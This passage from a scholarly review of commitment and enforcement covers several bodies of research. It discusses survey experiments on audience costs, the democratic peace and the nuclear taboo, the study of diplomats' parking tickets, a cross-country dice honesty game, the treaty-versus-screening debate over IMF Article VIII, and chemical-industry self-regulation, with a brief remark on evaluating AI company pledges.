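A leader's risk of removal depends on whether the people around him can act together safely. If he controls the secret police and all senior appointments, anyone who plots against him risks prison, and officials who owe him their jobs may lose them when he goes. Khrushchev had neither advantage. His colleagues secured the cooperation of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, before they removed him in 1964, and nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterwards. In Argentina, members of the military junta that ruled from 1976 to 1983 removed three presidents.

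Weeks found that states resisted threats from single-party regimes about as rarely as threats from democracies, but resisted threats from personal dictators much more often. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates are partly consistent with this, since personal dictators had smaller audience costs than democratic leaders. New democracies also met more resistance in Weeks's data, even though they held elections, perhaps because foreign governments could not yet tell whether anyone would enforce the rules.

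## Survey experiments on what citizens punish and what they refuse

In a survey experiment, researchers have people read about an invented crisis, vary one detail at random, and compare the groups' answers. This allows a small-scale version of a comparison that historians cannot make, such as the Suez crisis with and without the prime minister's ultimatum. Researchers can also have the imaginary leader break his threat, which avoids the selection problem that Schultz found in the historical record.

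### Do citizens punish broken threats?

Michael Tomz ran the best-known early test in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007). About 1,100 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. In one version the US president said he would stay out, and did. In another he threatened to push the invaders out and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

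The US stayed out of the war in both versions, so respondents could not have been punishing the president simply for failing to fight. But they may have disliked the threat itself rather than the failure to carry it out. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger tried to separate these motives in *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016) by adding a president who made the threat and then fought. They compared approval of the three presidents in two steps:

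- The *belligerence cost* is the change in approval from a president who stays out to one who threatens and fights.
- The *inconsistency cost* is the change from a president who threatens and fights to one who threatens and backs down.

The full audience cost is the sum of the penalties for belligerence and inconsistency. Among about 940 Americans, belligerence lowered approval by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale and inconsistency lowered it by 0.80, for a total of 1.36. About 41% of the apparent penalty for breaking a threat was therefore a reaction to belligerence.

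*The Generalizability of IR Experiments*, published in the American Political Science Review, repeated the experiment in seven democracies with about 3,000 people in each. The table shows the effects on approval, again in points on a seven-point scale.

| Country | Belligerence | Inconsistency | Full audience cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
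| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |
| United States | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Average | +0.19 | −0.85 | −0.66 |

An empty threat reduced approval in every country, but the average effect was about half of Kertzer and Brutger's original estimate. Reactions to belligerence varied so much that the average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

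The inconsistency column is hard to interpret because a president who backs down has both broken his word and kept the country out of a war. A Nigerian who wanted the war would disapprove of that president even if he didn't care about consistency. The full audience cost, in the last column, avoids this problem because it compares a president who stayed out with one who made an empty threat, and neither went to war. If people cared only about whether the country fought, they would approve of both equally and the column would be zero. It is negative in all seven countries, which is good evidence that people care about the threat as well as the outcome.

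Citizens punish empty threats for different reasons. The replication scored respondents from 1 to 5 on hawkishness, or general willingness to use force. Among the least hawkish, belligerence (making the threat) lowers a leader's rating by an estimated 0.46 points, and inconsistency (not carrying it out) lowers it by another 0.39. Among the most hawkish, belligerence raises the rating by 0.90 points, but inconsistency lowers it by 1.35. The overall penalty is fairly similar in the two groups, and the researchers found no strong evidence that it depends on hawkishness.

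Reactions to belligerence can also change over time. Americans punished it in the original experiment but rewarded it in the replication. The researchers suspect that the war in Ukraine had made helping an invaded country more popular, though they call this only suggestive.

### Do citizens punish broken promises of restraint?

All of these presidents threatened force. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Jack Levy and colleagues also studied the reverse case, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. They found that Americans disapproved of both, but judged leaders more harshly for backing out of a threat than for breaking a promise to stay out. If that holds generally, audience costs hold leaders to promises of restraint less strongly than to threats.

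*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* also tested whether people support torture less when their country has promised not to use it. Respondents read about the use of torture to get information from captured fighters, and some also learned that their country had signed treaties prohibiting it. This information reduced support for torture by an average of 0.19 points on a five-point scale, close to the 0.20 that Geoffrey Wallace found in his original American study. The reduction ranged from 0.44 in Nigeria to 0.08 in Germany, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

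The reduction was larger among people who felt a stronger obligation to obey international law. The estimated effect was about 0.27 for someone one point above the average on a five-point index of this feeling. This suggests that some citizens care about keeping a promise for its own sake. But a treaty also shows that many governments condemn torture, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of respect for the promise from the effect of being reminded that torture is wrong.

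Real leaders can also explain their decisions. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that a president who justified a retreat by citing new information lost less approval. Experiments in which the president offers no explanation may therefore overstate the penalty. A leader who breaks a promise of restraint can also cite new information, such as evidence that the danger has grown.

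### Do citizens refuse to attack a democracy?

In their 2013 experiments, Tomz and Weeks tested whether people are less willing to attack a democracy. They had 762 British and 1,273 American adults read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and had refused requests to stop. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Support for bombing its nuclear sites was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11.4 points lower in the US when the country was described as a democracy.

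In answer to further questions, respondents said they considered democracies less threatening and attacks on them less moral. Expected costs and chances of success explained little of the effect. This suggests that Kant's argument about the expense of war does not fully explain the democratic peace.

Only the moral part of this effect fits a moral disposition. A person who sees less of a threat expects to gain less from an attack, which lowers c in the earlier decision rule, c ≤ pA + m. Opposing the attack then takes little restraint. A person who considers the attack wrong has a higher m, and may oppose it even if it would make their own country safer.

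The experiments by Tomz and Weeks show that support for an attack fell when the target was a democracy, but the evidence on why is weaker. Tomz and Weeks randomly assigned the target's type of government but not the beliefs that followed from it, so it is difficult to say how much each belief contributed. Someone who already wanted to attack might call the target dangerous to justify attacking.

In the seven-country replication, describing the target as a democracy reduced support for an attack by an average of 0.18 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.40 in the original American data. The reduction was largest in Israel, at 0.33. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero in India and Nigeria, though more than 85% of Indian respondents called the scenario plausible.

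Respondents' own values may explain some of the variation. For a person with average support for democratic norms, the estimated reduction was 0.17 points. It was about 0.30 for someone one point higher on the five-point index and 0.04 for someone one point lower. India and Nigeria had the lowest average support for these norms, and Israel had the highest. Japan was an exception, with high support but a small effect. Respondents' values were not randomly assigned, so something else about them, such as their education or the news they follow, may be responsible.

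Whether the target was a democracy also affected support for an attack much less than which public the researchers surveyed. Average support ranged from 2.33 in Japan to 3.99 in Israel, a gap about nine times as large as the average effect of democracy. Israelis treated democracies more favourably than any other public did, but were still the most willing to attack. A public can therefore have a moral objection to attacking democracies and still readily support force.

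### Democracy or race?

In *Separate but Unequal*, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2024) argued that Americans who read the word "democracy" assume the country is mostly white, and that this assumption makes them reluctant to attack it. People high in *ethnocentrism*, a sense that one's own group is culturally and morally superior, should show the pattern most strongly. If this is right, apparent respect for democratic government is largely favouritism towards people who seem similar.

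They repeated the nuclear weapons scenario with 1,626 American adults in April 2022. Some respondents were told nothing about race, and others were told that the country was mostly white or mostly non-white. That autumn they surveyed another 2,659 Americans but dropped the mostly white version. The next table shows how much democracy reduced support for an attack, on a five-point scale.

| What respondents learned about race | First survey | Second survey |
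|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Mostly white | 0.31 | not asked |
| Mostly non-white | 0.19 | 0.31 |

In the second survey, the effect of democracy on respondents' willingness to attack was 45% smaller for a non-white country than for one whose race was not mentioned. In the first survey, nearly all of the democracy effect came from the more ethnocentric half of respondents, and among them it disappeared when the country was non-white. The less ethnocentric half treated democracies differently only when they learned the country's race. In the second survey, democracy reduced willingness to attack in both halves, by 0.72 in the more ethnocentric half and 0.40 in the less ethnocentric half.

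Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the same data and rejected the racial explanation. They pointed out that race can explain the effect only if the word "democracy" makes people think that a country is white and thinking this makes them less willing to attack it.

The first link looks weak. Baobao Zhang, Allan Dafoe and Devin Caughey had earlier asked people to guess the racial make-up of a country in a similar scenario. About 16% thought a democracy was likely to be majority white, compared with 6% for a non-democracy. When people described the country in their own words, none mentioned skin colour.

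By rough arithmetic, a 10-percentage-point difference is a problem for the theory. If democracy makes an extra 10% of people believe that a country is white, then to explain the full reduction of 0.31, this belief must reduce their support for an attack by 3.1 points (0.31 ÷ 0.10) on a scale that covers only 4. Explaining the reduction of 0.56 in the second survey would take 5.6 points, which is impossible. These figures combine different samples and treat a guess as a firm belief. But even if democracy changed three times as many people's beliefs, race would have to move their support by about a full point to explain the smaller effect.

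An effect that large would have been easy to see in the first survey, which randomly described countries as white or non-white. But when Tomz and Weeks compared the two descriptions, they found no statistically significant difference in support for an attack (p = 0.15). They also noted that Rathbun and colleagues had preregistered this prediction but barely mentioned in their article that it had failed.

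The two sides interpret the result for white countries in opposite ways. Rathbun and colleagues expected the democracy effect to stay the same when they described the country as white, because people already assume that democracies are white. Tomz and Weeks replied that this theory implies people also assume that non-democracies are not white, so describing both as white should remove the racial difference between them and the part of the democracy effect that race explains. The effect remained 0.31, so race did not seem to explain any of it.

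This is the most convincing part of the reply. The evidence on non-white countries is less clear. The 45% reduction in the second survey narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Even if the reduction is real, it may show only that being a democracy wins a non-white country less favour, not that assumptions about race explain why people favour democracies. The results for ethnocentrism are also fragile. The difference between more and less ethnocentric people was statistically significant in only one of three comparisons, and Tomz and Weeks found no such pattern when they measured ethnocentrism with questions about ethnic groups instead of culture.

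Rathbun and colleagues also looked for the association outside surveys. They used a statistical model, built from a large body of English text, that scores words as more similar when they appear in similar contexts. The similarity between words for democracy and words for peace was 0.43, but it fell to 0.26 when the researchers averaged in words such as "non-western". When Tomz and Weeks instead used the US government's list of racial categories and examples, the words for democracy were closer to the Black and Hispanic terms than to the white ones. Because the result reverses with another reasonable list of words, it provides little support for either side.

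Tomz and Weeks were defending their own earlier finding, and Weeks also co-wrote the seven-country replication, so fully independent tests would be useful. But Rathbun and colleagues had planned many of Tomz and Weeks's tests in advance, which left less room to choose convenient methods. On the published evidence, race probably does not explain most of Americans' reluctance to attack democracies. It could still weaken that reluctance towards non-white countries, and a larger survey that measured assumptions about race as well as ethnocentrism could test this properly.

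### Is nuclear non-use a moral taboo?

No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may explain why the US and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it explains less about wars against countries without nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that a moral prohibition developed after Hiroshima and helped restrain American leaders, for instance in Vietnam and in the 1991 Gulf War. Other scholars argue that leaders held back out of prudence, because they saw little military benefit in nuclear weapons or worried that using them would encourage others to do so.

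The decision rule describes this disagreement fairly well. If Tannenwald is right, leaders had a high m, but if the other scholars are right, c was usually low because leaders gave up little by using ordinary weapons. To tell the two explanations apart, we need to know what happens when nuclear weapons would clearly work better than ordinary ones.

In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino presented a sample of the American public with a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a site in Syria. The US could attack the site with nuclear or conventional weapons, and either strike would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success, while the chance for the conventional strike varied.

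| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 19% |
| 70% | about 39% |
| 45% | about 51% |

Most respondents avoided nuclear weapons when using them offered no advantage, but the proportion who preferred them rose by about 32 percentage points as the advantage grew. This looks more like a preference than a taboo. Still, about half of the respondents chose the conventional strike even when it was only half as likely to work as the nuclear one. Some of them may have had a firm moral objection, though the averages don't show how many.

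In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino described a hypothetical war that Iran had started. The US could continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or try to force a surrender by bombing an Iranian city. The attack on the city varied between respondents.

| Attack on the city | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, killing 100,000 civilians | about 56% |
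| Nuclear, killing 2 million civilians | about 48% |
| Conventional, killing 100,000 civilians | about 67% |

The first and last rows differ only in the type of weapon, so the difference in support between them, about 11 percentage points, reflects aversion to nuclear weapons as such. Raising the number of deaths twentyfold reduced support by only about 8 points. These results are hard to reconcile with a strong public taboo on nuclear weapons or a strong commitment to sparing civilians.

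Some later studies questioned how these surveys had been interpreted. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reworked the conventional bombing scenario and found considerable support for the rule against targeting civilians, especially when the survey prompted people to think about it. In *Greater Goods* (2020), Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein argued that people who favour a nuclear strike may also be acting on moral beliefs, such as retribution or loyalty to their own soldiers. If so, support for a strike does not show that morality is absent, because moral beliefs can lead people to support it, much as Doyle found that liberal principles could make dictatorships look like enemies.

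Americans do not seem to be unusual. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research to Britain, France and Israel and again found little sign of an absolute taboo on using nuclear weapons, although some publics were more willing to use them than others. Rathbun and colleagues point out that most such studies survey mainly white publics about conflict with non-white countries. Both American scenarios had targets in the Middle East, and we don't know how the same people would feel about a strike on a European city.

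The surveys make it less likely that American leaders held back mainly because voters would have found any use of nuclear weapons unforgivable. They don't directly refute Tannenwald's historical claim, which was mainly about officials. Presidents and generals have spent more time thinking about nuclear war than most respondents, and they could have strong scruples that the public lacks.

### What hypothetical scenarios leave out

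Survey respondents risk nothing by their answers. Someone who approves of a nuclear strike on a questionnaire may react differently to pictures of the dead, and someone who opposes a war may support it once soldiers from their town are fighting. The scenarios also state uncertain things as facts, such as that a strike has exactly a 45% chance of success. A real public doesn't get such exact odds, and it hears politicians and journalists argue over how dangerous the target is.

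Experiments also guarantee that respondents know about the threat or promise. Outside an experiment, many citizens may never notice that a leader has broken one, as Gartzke and Lupu pointed out when discussing the historical evidence. In the decision rule, the experiments therefore help estimate A, the penalty after people notice a breach, but not p, the chance that they notice.

A leader's approval is also only loosely connected to whether he loses office. A drop of 0.66 points on a seven-point scale could make him lose an election if many voters are nearly undecided, or change no votes if it comes mostly from his opponents getting angrier. Voters may also care more about jobs and prices. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019) partly addressed this in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* by asking Israelis and Americans to choose between imaginary candidates or parties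 that differed in many ways. Security policy influenced their choices as much as economic or religious policy did, and far more than a candidate's gender, race or experience. This doesn't show that a single broken promise would matter as much as a candidate's whole security policy.

### How public morality reaches a leader

Tomz and colleagues also ran an experiment on decision makers. They described a crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied the information they gave about public opinion. The legislators were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected that ignoring the public would do them serious political harm.

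This is good evidence that opinion affects politicians, although what legislators say they would do may differ from what they do in a crisis. It also helps connect the moral and institutional accounts of restraint. A voter may oppose an attack simply because they think it is wrong, and that opposition is an institutional constraint on a politician who wants to keep their seat, even one without scruples.

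In a survey experiment reported in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2018), Mark Bell and Kai Quek found that Chinese citizens, like people in Western countries, were more reluctant to use force against democracies than against autocracies. If the attitudes are similar, they cannot by themselves explain why peace is more reliable between two democracies than between a democracy and an autocracy. Institutions that make leaders answer to the public could be part of the explanation.

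Suppose a leader would gain 5 from an attack, and his own moral reluctance counts for 1 against it. The attack would cause enough moral outrage to bring a penalty of 8 on a fully accountable leader. If the country's institutions pass on three-quarters of that penalty, he expects 6, and the total of 7 is enough to stop him. If they pass on only a tenth, he expects 0.8 and attacks. He also attacks under the more accountable institutions if the full penalty is only 2, because he then expects 1.5. The expected penalty is the public's moral outrage multiplied by the leader's accountability, so he attacks if either is low enough.

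A free press, regular elections and an active civil society all help convey the public's anger to leaders. Hegre and colleagues found that an active civil society is a strong predictor of peace. Without these institutions, a moral public can still influence a leader who shares its beliefs, but the restraint then comes from the leader's own moral disposition and may end when someone else takes over.

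The same institutions also push leaders to attack when the public wants it. In the Iran scenario, a president who followed majority opinion would have chosen to destroy a city and kill 100,000 civilians, and greater accountability to voters would have made it harder to refuse. A real president who refused would do so because of personal scruples, a calculation about the consequences, or officials and allies who disagreed with the public.

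## Conduct when nobody can punish: diplomats, dice games and treaties

Survey respondents lose nothing by claiming to have scruples, so better evidence comes from people who could gain from breaking a rule and knew that nobody could punish them. Diplomats in New York were in that position for years, until the city gained a way to punish them.

### Diplomats who could ignore parking fines

Diplomats at the United Nations are immune from prosecution and lawsuits in the US. Until late 2002, New York could ticket diplomats' cars for parking violations but had no way to collect the fines. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking a driveway or business entrance.

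In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) used these tickets to compare officials from 149 countries. Most of them worked in the same part of Manhattan, had similar jobs and faced the same lack of enforcement. In the rule c ≤ pA + m, the expected penalty pA was close to zero for everyone, so large differences in conduct should mostly reflect the moral cost m.

In October 2002 the US State Department let the city remove the diplomatic plates from any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city quickly punished 30 countries as a warning to others. The table shows unpaid tickets per diplomat per year before and after the change. The corruption index combines ratings by experts and investors, and a higher number means more corruption.

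| Country | Corruption index, 1998 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | −1.07 | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 0.25 | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 0.50 | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 1.01 | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | −1.00 | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| Germany | −2.21 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Colombia | 0.61 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Norway | −2.35 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Kuwait's diplomats averaged about one unpaid parking ticket each per working day, while diplomats from 22 other countries had a rate that rounded to zero. If people obeyed rules only to avoid penalties, diplomats from every country would have parked wherever they liked.

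Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. After adjusting for the size of each mission, Fisman and Miguel estimated that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's would reduce tickets by about 80%. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from roughly 35% to 94%, and the simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Kuwait's diplomats had far more tickets than its level of corruption would predict, and Colombia's had far fewer.

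Enforcement cut the average country's unpaid tickets by 98%, from about 196 a year to about 4. Some diplomats may have started paying their fines, but Fisman and Miguel's estimate that includes paid tickets still implies a fall of roughly 94% in the annual rate. Tickets had already fallen after the attacks of September 2001, but the drop in late 2002 was much steeper and coincided with the new penalty.

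### What the tickets show about values and penalties

Suppose two diplomats each have ten chances a month to park illegally, with benefits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Parking illegally has a moral cost of 8 for one diplomat and 2 for the other. Without a penalty, the more scrupulous diplomat parks illegally twice and the less scrupulous one eight times. If the city introduces an expected penalty of 7, the more scrupulous diplomat stops and the other parks illegally once. Their values have not changed, but a researcher who arrived after the reform would see two people who almost always obey the rules.

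The real figures are similar. Diplomats from more corrupt countries still had proportionally more tickets after 2002, but the numbers were so small that the difference hardly affected whether people could use their driveways.

Fisman and Miguel concluded that enforcement had a larger effect in this setting than differences in norms. Their data support this, but they don't show that penalties generally matter more than values. The fall in tickets depended on how heavy the new penalty was, and the gap between countries depends on which ones are compared. Norway's record, for example, was already too good for any penalty to improve.

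Values also seem to have weakened without enforcement. Diplomats' unpaid tickets rose by an estimated 8.4% for each month they stayed in New York. The proportional rise was steepest among diplomats from the least corrupt countries, who started from a much lower level. Almost all of the rise happened before the city could punish anyone. Diplomats may have gradually learned that ignoring tickets had no consequences.

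### Were the diplomats really free to break the rules?

Fisman and Miguel found little evidence that foreign ministries punished their diplomats for bad parking. If ministries did, and those in less corrupt countries were stricter, the good behaviour of Norwegians might partly reflect a penalty at home. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave New York sooner. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 relevant stories, most of them about the general problem, so public embarrassment was probably rare. A former New York commissioner for UN affairs told Fisman and Miguel that missions rarely, if ever, punished their staff for tickets.

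They admit this is not conclusive. As with Schultz's audience costs, a penalty that works well would rarely appear in the record. The rise in tickets over time doesn't settle the matter either, because diplomats could have been losing their scruples or learning that their ministry didn't care.

Foreign aid may also have put pressure on diplomats. Those from countries that received American economic aid had roughly half as many unpaid tickets, other things equal. Fisman and Miguel attribute this to goodwill, but a government that depends on aid also has a reason to keep its diplomats from annoying the donor. *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the paper, reported that officials from countries with less favourable views of the US collected more tickets, but this result was not robust in the published article.

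The way governments choose diplomats could also distort the comparison. If a corrupt government gives New York postings to well-connected people as favours, its diplomats may be less scrupulous than its other officials. Fisman and Miguel had no rigorous test for this, but they considered it a minor problem because missions everywhere recruit educated, experienced people who speak English. Such recruitment makes diplomats more alike in their skills, but not necessarily in their honesty.

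Several simpler explanations fit the evidence poorly. Poverty does not seem to explain the pattern, which held after controlling for national income and government pay. Work pressure does not seem to explain it either, because diplomats from corrupt countries also collected more tickets late at night and well away from the UN. They were also more likely to block fire hydrants and narrow streets, so their violations were not limited to expired meters.

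The study is good evidence that people in the same situation hold themselves to different standards of conduct, and that an enforcer can hide most of those differences. It is weaker evidence about serious temptations, because illegal parking saves a diplomat only a few minutes or a garage fee, and many people who would never take a bribe might consider it trivial.

### Dice that nobody else could see

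Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz removed any remaining chance of punishment by making it impossible to catch anyone who lied. For *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (2016), they asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to each roll a die twice in a cup that only that student could see into, and to report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that many units of money, adjusted for local prices, and a 6 earned nothing.

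Nobody could tell whether a particular student had lied, but the average report was informative:

- If everyone is honest, the average is 2.5.
- If everyone claims the maximum, it is 5.
- If everyone reports the better of their two rolls, it is 125/36, or about 3.47.

Reporting the better roll is dishonest, but people can tell themselves that they did see the number. A student who rolls a 2 and then a 5 may feel only slightly guilty about reporting the 5, while one who rolls a 2 and then a 3 would have to make up a 5. The moral cost m therefore depends on the kind of lie as well as on the person.

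Gächter and Schulz compared the results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. They used data from 2003, when the students were too young to have contributed to them. In countries where such violations were less common than the world average, students claimed 3.17 on average. In the other countries they claimed 3.53, about the average expected if everybody had reported the better roll.

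Students everywhere took less money than they could have by lying. The less honest group took about 41% of the extra money available from lying, and the more honest group took 27%. The difference between the groups is clear, but it is smaller than the gap between either group and people with no scruples, who would take all the extra money.

The proportion of outright liars, however, had no relationship with corruption at home. Gächter and Schulz estimated it from the share of students who claimed a 5, after allowing for those who really rolled one. For example, if 30% claim a 5, that is 13.3 points more than the 16.7% expected by chance. Multiplying this by 6/5, because some outright liars would have rolled a real 5, gives 16%. Their estimates ranged from 0.3% to 38.3%. A corrupt environment seems to go with more small dishonesty, but not with more people who will take everything they can.

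Full honesty was less common in the countries with more rule violations. Estimates of the share of fully honest students ranged from 4.3% to 87%, but these extremes deserve little weight. Gächter and Schulz calculated each estimate by multiplying the share of students who admitted to rolling a 6 by six. With about 112 students per country, five more sixes by luck would raise the estimate by 27 percentage points.

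### Do institutions make people honest?

Students also claimed less in countries that had placed tighter legal limits on their rulers, even when Gächter and Schulz used measures of those limits from the 1890s. Neither today's students nor their parents could have influenced institutions in the 1890s. The result fits Kant's view that good morals follow from a good constitution. Children may learn what is normal from parents and public figures who have lived under those institutions.

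But the order of events doesn't prove that institutions were the cause. Honest communities may have found it easier to build good institutions, and then passed on both. Students from more individualist societies also claimed less, and such societies tend to have less corruption. Gächter and Schulz favour the view that institutions and values developed together. These histories would be hard to separate with only 23 countries.

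Wherever the students' scruples came from, they affected what the students did when no penalty was possible. But students playing for small sums are in a very different position from a president or a chief executive, and nobody in the game had promised anything.

### A treaty without an enforcer

Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement commits members to let people buy and use foreign currency for ordinary international payments, such as those for imports. A government running short of foreign currency has a strong reason to restrict these payments. The IMF neither rewards countries directly for accepting Article VIII nor punishes them for refusing, and a country can't formally withdraw once it has accepted.

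Beth Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that governments accept the obligation in order to reassure investors and traders. Breaking a formal treaty damages a government's reputation more than dropping an ordinary policy, so signing makes it harder for the government to reverse course. Using data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, she estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories.

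The difference in the raw data was even larger. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 country-years (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Much of that 50-point gap reflects existing differences between countries that sign and those that don't, and the dispute is about how much.

### How screening inflates the effect of a pledge

Even a little screening can make a pledge that barely constrains anyone look effective, because most of its signatories would have behaved well anyway.

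Suppose there are 50 careful companies and 50 careless ones. Without a pledge, a careful company has a 10% chance of releasing an untested product in a given year, and a careless one has a 70% chance. Signing a pledge to test every product lowers either chance by 5 percentage points. Forty of the careful companies sign, but only ten of the careless ones do.

| | Careful companies | Careless companies | Share releasing an untested product |
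|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40 | 10 | 17% |
| Did not sign | 10 | 40 | 58% |

Signatories look 41 points better, although the pledge improved their conduct by only 5. The other 36 points come entirely from who signed.

A researcher who knew which companies were careful could compare signatories with non-signatories of the same character and recover the true effect. Controlling for an imperfect measure of character removes only part of the error. Suppose the researcher has a rating that is right 80% of the time. Among companies rated careful, 8.5% of signatories release an untested product, compared with 40% of non-signatories. Among those rated careless, the figures are 35% and 66.5%. The apparent effect is 31.5 percentage points in both groups, still more than six times the true effect.

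### Did Article VIII change anything?

Jana von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) argued that Simmons's estimate had this fault. The IMF usually urged a country to accept Article VIII only after it had removed most or all of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, beginning about four years before they signed. Countries were more likely to impose restrictions in the years after signing than in the year they signed. Long before signing, future signatories already behaved better than countries that never signed.

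Von Stein then used a statistical model that tries to allow for causes researchers can't observe, such as a government's commitment to open markets. She found that countries that were surprisingly likely to sign were also surprisingly unlikely to impose restrictions. With this correction, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them and had almost no effect after that.

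She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Removing restrictions is politically difficult, so only a government that intends to stay open will do it. In Fearon's terms, that government's promise is believable because it has sunk costs, not because it has tied its hands.

In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Daniel Hopkins pointed out that a treaty can do both. A government may sign because it expects to comply, then keep its promise in an unforeseen crisis because it has staked its reputation on it. They also thought the treaty could cause good behaviour before signing, if governments were preparing to make a promise they could keep. A comparison that starts on the day of signing would then underestimate the treaty's effect.

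This is possible, but von Stein had a sensible answer. If governments improved their conduct to build a reputation as signatories, they would have little reason to relapse after signing. The slight relapse fits better with countries meeting an entry requirement.

Simmons and Hopkins had a stronger case against von Stein's statistics. Her model included a variable that equalled one only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing perfectly for those cases, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they also ran her model without the correction for hidden causes, the estimated effect in the year after a restriction rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the difference between her results and Simmons's therefore came from other choices, especially how each handled the time since a country's last restriction.

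Simmons and Hopkins then matched countries that signed with countries that did not but were similar in their past restrictions, income, growth and other factors, including openness to foreign investment as a sign of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than the matched countries.

That is close to Simmons's original figure, but the margin of error runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes von Stein's 13. Matching also can't account for plans that governments keep to themselves. In one set of matched countries, about 66% of both groups still had restrictions in the year before the signatories signed. Some of those signatories may already have decided to remove them and would have done so without Article VIII.

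The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both found some effect soon after a country removes its restrictions, and neither thought that countries sign at random. Article VIII probably constrains governments somewhat, but the data cannot show whether its effect is modest or large. Investors could also punish a breach by taking their money elsewhere, so even a pure constraining effect would be evidence of reputational pressure as much as of a moral commitment to keep promises.

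### Promises that ask for little

In the early 1990s, many scholars took encouragement from how well states kept their treaties with hardly any enforcement. Some, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that breaches should mostly be managed rather than punished. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. In the decision rule, c is then close to zero, and a government will keep its promise even if it has no scruples and fears no penalty.

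Suppose ten countries would each emit 95 tonnes of a pollutant without a treaty. If a treaty limits each country to 100 tonnes, all ten comply, but emissions don't fall. If the limit is 70 tonnes, and six countries cut to 70 while four keep emitting 95, compliance is only 60%, but average emissions fall to 80 tonnes. A treaty that states often break can therefore achieve more than one they always keep. The same caution applies to scores of how well AI companies keep their pledges, since a high score may only mean that the pledges were easy to keep.

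Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's *depth* as the size of the change it requires. They thought deeper agreements would usually need heavier penalties, because states have more to gain by cheating on them. States' record of keeping shallow promises is therefore poor evidence that they would keep deep ones without enforcement.

Their argument applies less neatly to Article VIII, which a government could find hard to follow during a currency crisis. But a government that signs while it has plenty of foreign currency may comply easily for years, and its record until then is little evidence of what it will do when exports collapse.

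## Industry self-regulation before AI

Companies in several industries have promised to be safer or cleaner than the law requires, and have checked their own conduct or each other's. Researchers call this *industry self-regulation*. The best-studied programme is the American chemical industry's, because US factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not they have promised to reduce them.

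### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body in the US, launched its self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. A careful company could do little about this alone, since most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

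Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which listed more than 100 management practices. But it set no targets for results, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress each year. The association could expel persistent offenders but had never done so, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

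King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

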